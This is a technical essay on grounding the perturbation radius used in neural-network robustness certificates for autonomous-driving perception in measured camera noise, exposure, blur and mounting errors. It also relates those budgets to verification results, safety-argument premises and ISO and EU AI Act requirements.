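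*Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) reports that these aberrations can significantly degrade driving networks and that existing optical requirements for driver-assistance cameras appear insufficient. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* says that nobody knows exactly what optical quality is needed. A certificate could help to determine this. An engineer would measure the full optical error of many windscreens with the camera's lens behind them, compute the blur kernel for each, and find the range of kernels over which the classifier is provably robust. The supplier could then make windscreens whose blur kernels fall within that range.

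### Brightness and exposure

A camera adjusts its exposure time and gain to keep the image at a target brightness, so the budget has to cover the remaining exposure error. Photographers measure exposure in stops, where one stop doubles or halves the light. With the tone curve *x*^(1/2.2), overexposure by one stop multiplies every grey level by 2^(1/2.2), or 1.37, up to the limit of 255. A dark digit rises from 20 to 27 and the white background from 180 to 247. The Airbus runway test used a different disturbance, adding the same number to every pixel. Multiplication by an uncertain factor is linear, and a verifier can represent the limit at 255 with standard operations, so one parameter is enough.

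The size of the exposure error depends mainly on how quickly the light changes. If a vehicle leaves a tunnel and the scene becomes 100 times brighter, the exposure is too high by 6.6 stops. A controller that removes half of the remaining error in each frame needs four frames to get below half a stop. At 30 frames per second this takes 0.13 seconds, in which a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2.7 metres. A budget of half a stop would cover ordinary driving, and those few frames would count as exceeding it. Extending the budget to 6.6 stops would be pointless because most of the sign would be pure white.

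To measure exposure error, an engineer can record the raw signal from a grey card or a sign of known reflectivity on drives through tunnels, under trees and towards the low sun. Exposure at the sign matters more than exposure across the whole image, because the controller may expose correctly for a bright sky and leave a shaded sign three stops too dark. In dim light, the camera also uses longer exposures and higher gain, which increase blur and noise.

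A single factor applied to the whole crop cannot describe a tree's shadow across half of a sign, or a reflection that moves over the surface as the vehicle approaches. These effects could have their own ranges, but the number of parameters grows quickly.

### Sets learned from paired recordings

Researchers have tried to avoid writing down a physical model at all. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start with pairs of images, one ordinary and one disturbed, and train a generator *g* to turn the first into the second. The generator also receives a list of numbers *z*, the latent code, which selects the variation. The budget is every image the generator can produce from *x* with a code of limited length:

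*S*(*x*) = { *g*(*z*, *x*) : ‖*z*‖ ≤ ε }.

Here ε has no physical unit, but engineers can still set it from data. A second network finds the code for each recorded pair, and the engineer sets ε to a radius that contains the desired share of these codes. For one generator, radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 contained 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes. That generator was trained on 12 software effects such as fog and blur, so the percentages describe simulated effects. For another generator, trained on photographs of a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, the same calculation would describe variation in real lighting, at least for similar scenes.

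Wong and Kolter require that the set contain a close approximation of each real disturbed image, and they prove that successful training achieves this. For the lighting generator, the average approximation error was still 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on the 0-to-1 scale, as their definition suggests, each pixel value is typically off by about 20 grey levels. To include the real photographs, the budget would need an L2 ball around every generated image. For the traffic-sign crop, the ball's radius would be about 8.6, nearly three times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

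Their guarantees come from randomised smoothing over the latent code. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives deterministic guarantees by joining the generator to the classifier and verifying the two as one network. Generators usually end in S-shaped functions that verifiers bound only loosely, so the method tightens the bounds wherever they lead to a false counterexample. On 100 small photographs with Gaussian blur, it proved robustness in all 100 cases at a latent radius of 0.1 and in 94 at 0.5. For fog, the number fell from 84 to 11 over the same radii.

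These radii are small compared with the 3.9 that Wong and Kolter needed to contain half of their codes, although radii from different generators are not strictly comparable. What a certificate covers also depends on where the region is centred. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* describes a competition benchmark, based on this work, in which the ball is centred on the average disturbance for the image. A fog certificate centred this way would cover images with roughly average fog and might leave out both clear air and the thickest fog. Although the benchmark is called "real-world distribution shifts", it uses slanted handwritten digits.

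Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They recommend inspecting the generated images and the counterexamples, since a counterexample may reveal a fault in the generator instead of the classifier. They also note that paired recordings are expensive, because they require photographing the same street at different times of day. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the same limitation three years later. A physical fog model can also be wrong, but an engineer can check its one coefficient against a visibility meter, which is impossible for a latent code.

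### Do simulated disturbances match real ones?

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) provide a rare comparison of simulated and real disturbances on a real vehicle. They tested driving software with 72 kinds of simulated camera and lidar disturbance, first on recordings and then, where the computer was fast enough, in a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. A network that steers from camera images also drove with real mud on the windscreen, real raindrops, low sun and a wet road.

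The network did not fail with simulated raindrops, even at the highest of five severity levels. With real raindrops, it failed in all three runs, after completing between 35% and 61% of the route. Simulated sun glare caused failures at the three highest levels, and real glare caused a collision in every run. A certificate over the simulated raindrops might therefore have held while the vehicle failed in actual rain. The comparison is not exact, because the real-weather runs took place on different days and used a slightly longer route.

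The lidar results differed between the team's three fog simulations. At their worst settings, the software kept 87%, 73% and 52% of its original detections. The levels are not tied to a common visibility, so we can't tell from these figures which simulation is right. The simplest one, which caused a collision at every level on the road, removes each point with a probability that depends only on its distance and adds false returns near the sensor. But real fog should remove returns from dark surfaces first, because their echoes are already weaker.

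Inaccurate simulations can still help training by adding variety. After additional training on simulated disturbances, the steering network completed all 12 runs with real mud, raindrops, glare and wet road, while the original completed one. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the simulated effects were simple and did not closely match the real ones. A certificate, however, applies to a real image only if that image lies inside the certified region.

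An engineer can test the fog model by photographing a sign on a clear day and again in fog next to a visibility meter. The model predicts the foggy crop from the clear one, and its error is the difference from the real foggy crop that noise doesn't explain. The certified region should contain the model's images and every image within that error of them. In the example of a sign 30 metres away in fog with 50 metres' visibility, the digits and background differ by only 17 grey levels. If the error were 9 grey levels, the region would include a blank sign, because the digits and background could each shift far enough to match. The model would therefore have to be accurate to within 8 grey levels.

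## How are the error sources combined, and what is the total compared with?

An engineer can combine errors that share a unit by adding either their limits or their variances. Errors in different units, such as degrees of yaw and grey levels of noise, have to be combined through one chain of transformations that produces the images to be certified. The engineer then compares the resulting budget with the largest disturbance the network provably tolerates.

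### Errors in the same unit

Suppose a vehicle uses a map to predict where a traffic sign will appear in the camera image, and crops the image there. Three errors move the sign sideways within the crop. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a mounting error of up to 0.1 degrees moves it by up to 1.7 pixels, and vibration of up to 0.05 degrees moves it by up to 0.9 pixels. At a distance of 30 metres, a map error of up to 5 cm moves it by up to 1.7 pixels.

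The worst-case sum is 1.7 + 0.9 + 1.7 = 4.3 pixels. It holds however the errors are related, as long as each stays within its own limit. The root-sum-square is smaller:

√(1.7² + 0.9² + 1.7²) = 2.6 pixels.

This rule comes from the variance of a sum. If two errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, their sum has variance σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. The last term is zero if the errors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the standard deviation of the total is σ₁ + σ₂, which is the worst-case sum again.

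Root-sum-square also requires each limit to be the same multiple of its error's standard deviation. The combined limit then has the same coverage as the individual limits only if the total error has a similar distribution to its parts, as it does when the errors are normal. Root-sum-square doesn't work for hard limits. If two independent errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1 pixel, the root-sum-square is 1.4 pixels, but the magnitude of their total exceeds this in 8.6% of cases.

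The mounting error causes a further problem because it stays the same in every frame. The 2.6-pixel total describes a vehicle picked at random. If one vehicle's mounting error is at its limit of 1.7 pixels, only 0.8 pixels remain in that direction for vibration and map error, whose root-sum-square is 1.9 pixels. With limits of three standard deviations, this vehicle's total error would exceed 2.6 pixels in about one case in ten. Adding the fixed error in full to the root-sum-square of the others is safer and gives 3.6 pixels.

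### Pose, then blur, then noise

Converting pose errors into grey levels and adding the sensor noise would give a uselessly large budget, because even a small shift can change some pixels almost completely. The engineer should instead apply the disturbances in the order in which they occur. Let *s* be the light from the scene, *W*_ψ the change of view due to a pose error ψ, *K*_z a blur of strength *z*, *n* the sensor noise and *T* the image pipeline. The network receives

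*x′* = *T*(*K*_z(*W*_ψ(*s*)) + *n*).

The budget is the set of all *x′* that result when ψ, *z* and *n* vary within their limits.

Sensor noise arises after the blur. If a simulation added the noise first, a blur with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.3 to 0.8 grey levels, and the resulting budget would be too small. The order of pose and blur also matters for some movements. Rolling an image after a horizontal blur gives a slanted blur, while a camera that vibrates sideways always blurs along its own rows. A sideways shift and a uniform blur give the same image in either order, except at the borders.

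Separate certificates for pose, blur and noise do not prove robustness to all of them together. Consider a toy classifier that tells a 3 from an 8 by a bright gap in the digit's outline. The gap is one pixel wide and 100 grey levels brighter than the stroke around it. The classifier recognises a 3 as long as the brightest pixel in the gap is at least 40 grey levels brighter than the stroke. The budget allows a shift of up to half a pixel across the gap, a blur of up to two pixels in the same direction, and noise of up to 8 grey levels in each value. Ignoring the tone curve, the smallest remaining contrasts are:

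| Disturbance | Smallest contrast (grey levels) | Still a 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift alone | 50 | Yes |
| Blur alone | 50 | Yes |
| Noise alone | 84 | Yes |
| Shift and blur | 37.5 | No |
| Shift, blur and noise | 21.5 | No |

All three separate certificates would hold even though the classifier fails when the camera is slightly misaligned and the image is also slightly blurred. Only checking the joint region would reveal this failure. That takes much more computation, because cutting three parameter ranges into ten pieces each gives 1,000 combinations to check instead of 30 pieces. Even with the wildfire detector's four parameters, proofs took hours on average.

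Exceedance probabilities are easier to combine. The chance that at least one source leaves its range is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the sources are related. Multiplying the probabilities is riskier because the sources may be related. If the largest blur and the largest noise each occur in 1% of frames, both could occur in the same 1%, because dim light lengthens the exposure and raises the gain. An engineer who multiplied the probabilities would expect both in only one frame in 10,000 and might leave that combination out of the budget.

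### How many units a bound needs

Suppose an engineer measures the yaw error of *n* cameras, chosen independently from production, and uses the largest error as the limit. This limit covers less than 99.9% of all cameras only if every measured camera happens to lie below the true 99.9% point, which has a probability of 0.999^*n*. To be 95% confident in the limit, the engineer needs

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ 2,995.

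The calculation makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. It uses order statistics, which describe the values of a sorted sample. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, apply the same statistics to the robustness of neural networks. The required sample grows quickly with the coverage:

| Share of units below the largest error seen | Independent units needed for 95% confidence |
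|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The result doesn't limit how far the remaining units lie beyond the largest error seen. Confidence also drops when several such limits go into one budget. If three limits each have 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three hold is only 85%. Raising that to 95% takes 4,093 units for each source.

The units must also be independent. A camera can record 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they all share one mounting error and nearly the same temperature. Taking 60 frames from each of 50 cameras also gives 3,000 readings, but the sample size is only 50 for an error that stays fixed within each camera. The largest error among those 50 cameras covers only about 94% of the fleet. For fog, each independent unit is probably a separate episode, so collecting 2,995 of them could take years.

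Assuming a distribution reduces the number of cameras the engineer needs to measure. If yaw errors are normal, the engineer can measure 100 cameras and set the limit about 3.5 standard deviations above the sample mean, which gives the same 99.9% coverage and 95% confidence. If the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, 3.1 standard deviations would be enough. The extra margin allows for sampling error in estimating them.

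Rare units may not follow the assumed distribution. Suppose 99% of cameras have yaw errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 degrees, and the other 1% were knocked during repairs and have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. A sample of 100 cameras has a 37% chance of containing no knocked ones. In that case, the normal formula would give a limit of about 0.11 degrees, and 0.4% of the fleet would exceed it in each direction instead of 0.1%. The misalignments of the 150 wearable devices in *RoboCap* looked normally distributed, but 150 devices are too few to show whether the worst unit in a thousand fits the same curve.

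### Heat and age

Measurements on new cameras at room temperature don't cover older cameras or other temperatures. With the dark current and exposure time assumed earlier, heating the example camera's sensor to 65 °C raises the night noise of a 20-electron pixel from 6.5 to 7.5 grey levels, and heating it to 85 °C raises the noise to 11.

An engineer can set one budget for the sensor's highest permitted temperature or make the budget depend on a temperature reading. A temperature-dependent budget gives smaller perturbation regions on cool days but requires a reliable thermometer and certificates for several temperatures. Heat may also bend the camera's bracket. Noise and misalignment then increase together, so the engineer shouldn't treat them as independent.

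Ageing usually adds drift to the error a unit had when new. If a mount creeps by 0.01 degrees a year, it drifts 0.1 degrees in ten years, as much as the entire mounting tolerance in the example. When all mounts creep in the same direction, the drift belongs in the worst-case sum. Recalibration every two years would limit the drift to 0.02 degrees plus the recalibration error. Temperature-cycling benches such as Kettelgerdes's can supply early figures, but their accuracy depends on how well the cycles imitate years on the road, so the manufacturer should also measure units returned from service.

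### A maximum error as a contract

Once the budget is known, the engineer needs to find out how much disturbance the network tolerates. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) proposes using this amount as an interface between two design teams. The network's designers assume a maximum sensor error and prove robustness up to it, and the sensor's designers guarantee that the error stays below it. Under this arrangement, which engineers call an assume-guarantee contract, each team can change its own part without consulting the other as long as the agreed limit still holds.

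Their maximum perturbation bound for a class *m*, written Φ_m, covers every input for which the network gives class *m* at least α times the probability of any other class. It is the largest number such that, for all changes ε₁ to ε_d to the *d* input values,

|ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |ε_d| < Φ_m

ensures that at most *k* − 1 other classes become as probable as *m* or more probable. The bound for the whole network is the smallest Φ_m. To compute Φ_m, an integer programme searches for the input and the change that break the condition with the smallest total.

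The bound covers every input, including the next frame, whereas an ordinary certificate is tied to a reference image. Some of these inputs are meaningless pictures that lie very close to a boundary between classes. The factor α excludes inputs on which the network is unsure. Cheng and colleagues write that an α of 25 leaves only inputs whose leading class has a probability above 95%. That is correct for two classes, but with 43 classes of traffic sign the probability could be as low as 37%.

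The experiments use *k* = 2, which allows one other class to rank above the original. A 30 km/h sign could therefore be classified as an 80 km/h sign without violating the bound. A contract for a traffic-sign classifier would need *k* = 1.

The sum of absolute changes is a poor way to limit camera noise. For the traffic-sign crop, daytime noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 grey levels adds up to about 12,700 grey levels, or 50 on the 0-to-1 scale. A contract with that limit would also allow 50 values to change from 0 to 1, enough to recolour 16 pixels completely and add a short stroke to a digit. Cheng and colleagues chose this norm for simplicity and note that others are possible, and that such bounds do not generally cover scaling or rotation.

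Computation is another limit. For a small game-playing agent with 27 inputs, the bound rose from 0.15 at α = 1.1 to 1.27 at α = 1.7, and each calculation took less than half a second. A 60-input network for simulated motorway driving took 37 minutes, even with 360 parallel processes. For digit classifiers with 576 inputs, the published results cover only checks around single images, and the traffic-sign crop has 21 times as many inputs.

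### Critical epsilon and its distribution

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) defines an image's critical epsilon as the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct class. The paper estimates this radius by binary search, much as DeepCert does for levels of haze. When the verifier runs out of time or memory, a gap remains between the largest proven radius and the smallest one with a counterexample, and the method reports the proven radius.

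Repeating this for many images gives a distribution, which can reveal differences that don't show at a single radius. In a test on handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all the training images it had classified correctly, compared with 93% for a second network. At a radius of 0.04, the first was robust on only 49% and the second on 66%. Which network is better therefore depends on the sensor, so a measured budget would settle the choice.

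For 11 of 12 ordinary digit classifiers, a statistical test on about 100 images per network found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the critical epsilons were roughly normal. When Bosman and colleagues checked five networks with 400 other images each, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They think the test is too strict for large samples of rounded values. But larger samples also make real departures easier to detect, so the log-normal shape is a doubtful basis for claims about the least robust image in a thousand.

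The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Robustness on individual images varied more between networks. The average rank correlation between two networks' critical epsilons was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an engineer can't assume that a new network will be least robust on the same signs as the old one.

Bosman and colleagues also tested two fully connected networks on German traffic signs. With ordinary training, their average proven radii on test images were 0.007 and 0.008, or about two grey levels. Training on attacked images raised the averages to between 0.014 and 0.027, or roughly four to seven grey levels, but reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 59% and 67%. The example camera needs a radius of 12 grey levels by day if certificates are centred on recorded images.

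These averages may understate the networks' robustness. For one of the specially trained networks, the search hit a time or memory limit inside the critical range on 85% of the images. That network's average proven radius was about four grey levels, while the smallest counterexamples averaged about 11. The convolutional networks were more accurate, but their proven radii were mostly zero, so their results are of little use for setting requirements.

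The average perturbation that images tolerate is also the wrong figure to compare with a budget, because many images tolerate less. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose the robustness margin, which is the radius at which the network is still robust on a chosen share of correctly classified images, such as 95%. They used three networks that classify digits to compare two ways of estimating it, one based on order statistics and one that assumes a log-normal distribution. The order-statistics method needed about 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the log-normal method needed about 100. The order-statistics method was unreliable with fewer than 20 images.

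Kielhöfer and colleagues present the margin as a way to avoid choosing an epsilon in advance, since that choice requires expert knowledge. A measured budget already supplies the epsilon, so the engineer can simply check how many images are robust at that radius. The full distribution of critical epsilons is still useful because it shows how much room is left for ageing or a noisier replacement camera, but it takes a lot of computation. Claiming that 99.9% of images tolerate more than the smallest critical epsilon found would require testing 2,995 images. At the seven hours per image that one traffic-sign network needed, that is about 21,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

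### The smallest noise that leads to an accident

A wrong output in one frame may be harmless if the next frames correct it. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates the smallest sensor noise that can make a controlled system reach an unsafe state, such as a collision. At each step, the controller reads the noisy state and picks one of a few actions, and a simulator computes the next state.

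The method builds a tree of possible futures:

1. The starting state is the root, and each possible action leads to a new state.
2. For each action, a verifier finds the smallest reading error that would make the network choose it. The action that the network would choose anyway needs no error.
3. The search always continues from the unexplored state that needs the least noise. The noise of a whole path is the largest error at any of its steps.
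4. The search ends when it reaches an unsafe state. Any path with less noise would have come up earlier, so no smaller noise can cause an accident from that start within the time covered.

If the search stops early, the noise level it has reached is still a proven lower bound. All results are accurate to 0.01% of the sensor range, the tolerance of the binary search in step 2.

Krish and colleagues tested four simulated systems. For a neural network version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, errors of 0.63% of the sensor range were enough to cause a collision. A cart balancing a pole failed at 1.6%, and an aircraft rejoining a formation failed at 7.1%, or just under 100 feet of position error. The fourth, a lunar lander, crashed from many starting states even without noise. The abstract's figure of less than 1% therefore fits ACAS Xu but not the cart or the formation flight.

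The method can also show which sensor needs the tightest tolerance. In ACAS Xu, when only the direction of the other aircraft was uncertain, an error of about 5 degrees could cause a collision. The system tolerated much larger errors in the other two inputs, relative to their ranges. An engineer could compare the 5 degrees directly with the measured error of a direction sensor.

Attack software is a less reliable guide to tolerance. On the cart, two published attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7% of the sensor range, so a test based on them would have overestimated the tolerance by a factor of about eight. A third attack first succeeded at 1.65%, close to the true tolerance.

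No accident in these results came from an error at a single step, and most ACAS Xu collisions needed errors in more than 75% of the steps. This is partly because the search was designed to favor many small errors over one large error. Random noise would rarely produce such a sequence. A miscalibrated sensor is more worrying because it is wrong in every frame, although a constant error would not necessarily produce such a sequence either.

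The method works only for controllers with a few separate actions and for short runs, which Krish and colleagues limited to 15 steps for the cart. When they replayed the harmful readings on a formation-flight controller with continuous steering, the aircraft came close but did not collide. The guarantee also applies to only one starting state at a time, and sampling other starts can find worse cases but can't rule them out. A controller that takes camera images as input would be far harder to analyse than these four systems, which take only a few numbers, such as distances and angles.

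### When the budget is larger than the tolerance

If the measured budget is 12 grey levels and the verifier proves robustness only up to 4, the engineer should first look for counterexamples between 4 and 12. A counterexample shows that the network is sensitive within the budget. If there are none, the verifier may be too weak, and a longer run or a different tool costs less than a new camera. A tighter description of the disturbance can also help, such as separate limits for each pixel or a root-sum-square for errors shown to be independent.

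A better sensor reduces the budget. Halving shot noise takes four times as many electrons per pixel. Pixels twice as wide would collect that many, but on a chip of the same size, a sign 30 metres away would then span 10 pixels instead of 20. An exposure four times as long would also collect enough electrons, but it would produce four times the motion blur.

Narrowing the ODD removes the conditions that need the largest budget. At the same image brightness, limiting the example camera's gain to 4 instead of 16 would reduce its night noise from 6.5 to 2.9 grey levels. On darker roads, the vehicle would then have to treat signs as unread and slow down or use another source for the speed limit. The restriction works only if the vehicle can detect when it has left the permitted conditions, which is easy for gain and harder for fog.

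Retraining raises the tolerance instead. In Bosman and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, it at least doubled the average proven radius, but accuracy fell by 12 to 21 percentage points. Stable answers do not make a classifier safer if it misreads a third of clear signs. Larger networks or training methods designed for certification may offer a better trade-off. The engineer should measure accuracy and certified robustness together at the required radius.

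The remaining option is to make a weaker claim, using sampling to show that errors are rare under the measured noise. If 29,956 independent simulated disturbances cause no error, the error rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This takes minutes on a modern processor and works for any network. However, the result holds only for the signs, conditions and noise in the simulation. At 30 crops a second, an error rate of one in 10,000 could still mean a wrong reading every five and a half minutes.

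## What does a safety argument lack when epsilon is arbitrary, and what does measurement add?

A safety argument with an arbitrary epsilon lacks evidence about how often real disturbances stay inside the certified region and whether the certificate suits the camera in the vehicle. Measuring sensor noise can provide that evidence, but it does not show that the classifier reads signs correctly, that the test images represent the road, or that the certified property matters for safety.

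An argument that leads from a certificate to a safety claim needs six premises:

1. The network's answer on the reference input is correct.
2. No input in the certified region changes that answer.
3. Real disturbances fall inside the region with a stated probability.
4. The reference inputs represent the ODD.
5. The sensor and image pipeline in each vehicle match those that the engineers measured.
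6. The certified property of the output matters for safety.

A verifier proves only premise 2. The other five need evidence from labels, measurements, driving data, production records and a hazard analysis.

### The argument with a radius of 8/255

Suppose engineers certify the traffic-sign classifier at 8/255, a value made common by research on adversarial attacks. The proof is as valid as one at any other radius, provided that the verifier has no bugs and the vehicle's chip computes what the verifier assumed.

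Premise 3 has no support, because nobody derived the radius of 8 from a camera. For the example camera, about 15% of new daytime captures and nearly all night captures fall outside a ball of that radius around a recorded image. Those figures come from a noise model, without which the engineers would have no probability to put into the argument.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors include engineers from Airbus, Renault and Continental. It states that the result of a robustness analysis depends strictly on the definitions of "small" and "perturbation". The analyst has to choose a measure of similarity between two inputs to define "small", and needs a model of what alters the input values to define "perturbation". That model should be realistic for the conditions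 in which the system will operate. Engineers who adopt 8/255 rely on convention to define "small" and do not model what causes the perturbation.

Premise 5 also has no support, because it compares the vehicle's camera with a measured one, and nobody has measured a camera. If a supplier replaced the sensor with a cheaper one that was twice as noisy, the certificate at 8/255 would still be mathematically valid, and nothing in the argument would prompt anyone to review it.

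The value 8/255 could still turn out to be right. A camera whose noise is 0.87 grey levels after processing needs a radius of 8 grey levels if only one new capture in a million is to fall outside it. If engineers choose 8/255 and later measure such a camera, the measurement justifies the radius for that camera from then on.

### The argument with a measured budget

For the example camera, a radius of 12 grey levels around a recorded daytime image leaves out about one new capture in a million, which gives premise 3 a number. Premise 5 becomes a checkable list that includes the sensor model, the range of gain and temperature, and the software version of each processing stage. If a supplier changes the sensor, the engineers know they must measure again and may have to certify again.

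The larger radius makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. Some images that pass at 8 grey levels will fail at 12, so the engineers may get fewer certificates. They lose no evidence about noise, because the certificates at 8 never covered the camera's noise with the required probability.

A measured budget still depends on human decisions. Delseny and colleagues point out that every tool for robustness analysis does, since even random perturbations come from a range that a person has defined. Here the engineers assume a normal distribution for rare errors, accept one exceedance in a million, and decide which disturbances to include. Other people can test the assumed distribution against data and dispute the other two decisions. The choice of disturbances probably matters most, because even a carefully measured noise budget provides no evidence about raindrops.

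### Premises that sensor measurements don't support

Premise 1, that the classifier is right about the reference image, depends on the label. Someone has to look at the crop and decide that it shows a 30 km/h sign, and the network has to classify it as one. Changing the radius from 8 to 12 grey levels affects neither the label nor the network's classification of that image.

The certified images have to represent the ODD (premise 4), because local robustness guarantees do not extend to other samples, according to ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The standard covers formal methods such as certificates. A global guarantee over all valid inputs would remove the problem. ISO/IEC considers such guarantees practical where each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision avoidance, and harder to specify where it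 doesn't. The 5,000th value of a traffic-sign crop has none, so nobody can state a valid range for it.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) describes how to obtain representative data for a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The developer lists every external condition the system may meet and the expected frequency of each. A separate certification dataset then covers those conditions. Preferably an independent party collects it, but it should at least come from different flights than the training data.

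For traffic signs, 43 classes at four distances, in three levels of light and four kinds of weather, make 2,064 combinations. A random sample of 2,995 crops would contain fewer than two per combination on average, and many rare combinations would not appear at all. The sample may still be large enough to support a claim about the average sign, but it gives no assurance about a particular rare sign in the rain at dusk.

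Even careful data collection can miss differences that affect accuracy. Delseny and colleagues describe a study in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original methods closely. Leading networks lost 3% to 15% accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop. If a rebuilt test set can lower accuracy this much, a new town or season could too.

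Certifying larger regions is one way to cover more of the ODD. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, University of York guidance by Grese and Pasareanu, describes a technique that groups similar data points with the same label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. They expect these regions to be larger than regions around single points. The technique suits inputs with a few meaningful features better than raw pixels, because a ball wide enough to contain two slightly shifted photographs of one sign would probably also contain images of other signs.

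The last premise concerns what the certificate proves about the output. An ordinary certificate rules out every change of class, though only some changes are dangerous. Reading a 30 km/h sign as 80 could cause a crash, while confusing two signs that both mean "road works ahead" might change nothing. Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, which rules out one specific wrong answer. In their example, a network estimates a driver's reaction time, and the proof shows that it never labels a fast reaction as slow within the region. An engineer could similarly prove that no image in the region makes the classifier read a higher limit than the true one. This is easier to prove than full robustness and addresses the hazard more directly. It still doesn't cover signs that the detector overlooks, because the classifier never receives them.

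### A fragment for the traffic-sign classifier

The following fragment supports the narrow claim that, by day and at a gain of 1, the classifier reads a clean speed-limit sign as a higher limit in at most about 0.1% of cases, despite sensor noise. The vehicle reads each sign once, from a fixed distance. The evidence is hypothetical.

| Premise | Evidence | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct on the reference input | Two people labelled each of 2,995 crops independently, and the classifier agreed with both | Both people may misread a worn sign |
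| 2. Nothing in the region changes the answer to a higher limit | A verifier proved this for all 2,995 crops at a radius of 12 grey levels | Bugs in the verifier, and rounding on the vehicle's chip |
| 3. Noise stays in the region | Photon transfer tests and repeated captures gave a noise of 1.3 grey levels, so about one new capture in a million falls outside | Errors beyond six standard deviations may not follow the normal curve, and the red values may be noisier |
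| 4. The crops represent the ODD | Each crop shows a different sign, chosen at random from the roads in the ODD and recorded on drives not used for training | Signs on one route share weather and light, so the sample may be less varied than its size suggests |
| 5. Deployed cameras match | Production records show the same sensor and software, and each vehicle stores its gain | Heat, ageing and later software updates |
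| 6. The property matters | A hazard analysis identified over-reading a speed limit as dangerous | Missed signs and misplaced crops cause the same hazard |

The second row is currently the hardest to fill. In Bosman and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, even the networks trained on attacked images had average proven radii well below 12 grey levels.

If the evidence existed, two probabilities would determine the strength of the claim. Let *u* be the share of signs on which the classifier would misread the reference crop or fail certification, and let *e* be the exceedance probability. Then

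P(reading too high a limit) ≤ *u* + *e*.

With 2,995 independent crops and no failure, *u* is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The noise measurement gives an *e* of 0.0001%. Uncertainty about which signs the vehicle will meet therefore contributes a thousand times more than sensor noise. Lowering *e* to one in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged, so collecting more signs would help more. For a vehicle that passes 10,000 speed-limit signs a year, a bound of 0.1% would still allow ten wrong readings.

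Testing the classifier on the same 2,995 crops, without certificates, would also bound its error rate at 0.1%, but only for cameras like those that recorded the crops. If five test cameras recorded them all, the result doesn't cover a production camera with a noisier sensor or a faulty row of pixels. The certificates extend the result to every camera whose errors stay within 12 grey levels of the recorded values, and measurements across the fleet show how many cameras do. If the radius isn't based on measurements, nobody knows how many cameras the certificates cover.

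### What standards and regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act in *Lost in Vagueness* for setting this goal without parameters, metrics or thresholds and leaving the details to standards. They argue that robustness means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which perturbations the system must withstand. Providers left to decide this alone may choose arbitrarily. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, and further standards that identify the relevant risks in each field.

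ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires developers to describe a network's domain using clearly defined attributes and recommends bounding these attributes in the robustness specification. This favours parameter ranges such as degrees of yaw or metres of visibility. But the standard's examples of attributes include pixel intensity, so a developer who writes "8/255" has arguably followed the recommendation. Another example in the standard describes a certificate for rotations within 5 degrees. It only illustrates a local property and doesn't relate the 5 degrees to any camera mount.

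ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), Part 3 of the series, covers statistical methods and is still a draft. It recommends that developers describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the expected perturbations. Giving an epsilon of 8/255 without justification would not meet this recommendation. Developers can start from the intended domain and break it down, for example into weather, lighting and road conditions, or start from disturbances observed in the field. They must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations, not only each one separately.

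However, the draft contains no method for deriving that intensity from sensor measurements. Its rules for thresholds concern how much accuracy a network may lose or how often it may fail. Developers have to set these thresholds beforehand from the task, the domain, existing knowledge and good practice. A developer could return to the convention by citing 8/255 as good practice because so many papers use it. Developers who set no threshold at the start have to define one later, taking the network's baseline performance into account, so they might choose one that the network already meets. Before the date of this draft, Tamponi and colleagues had doubted that one more part in the series could provide enough detail for every application.

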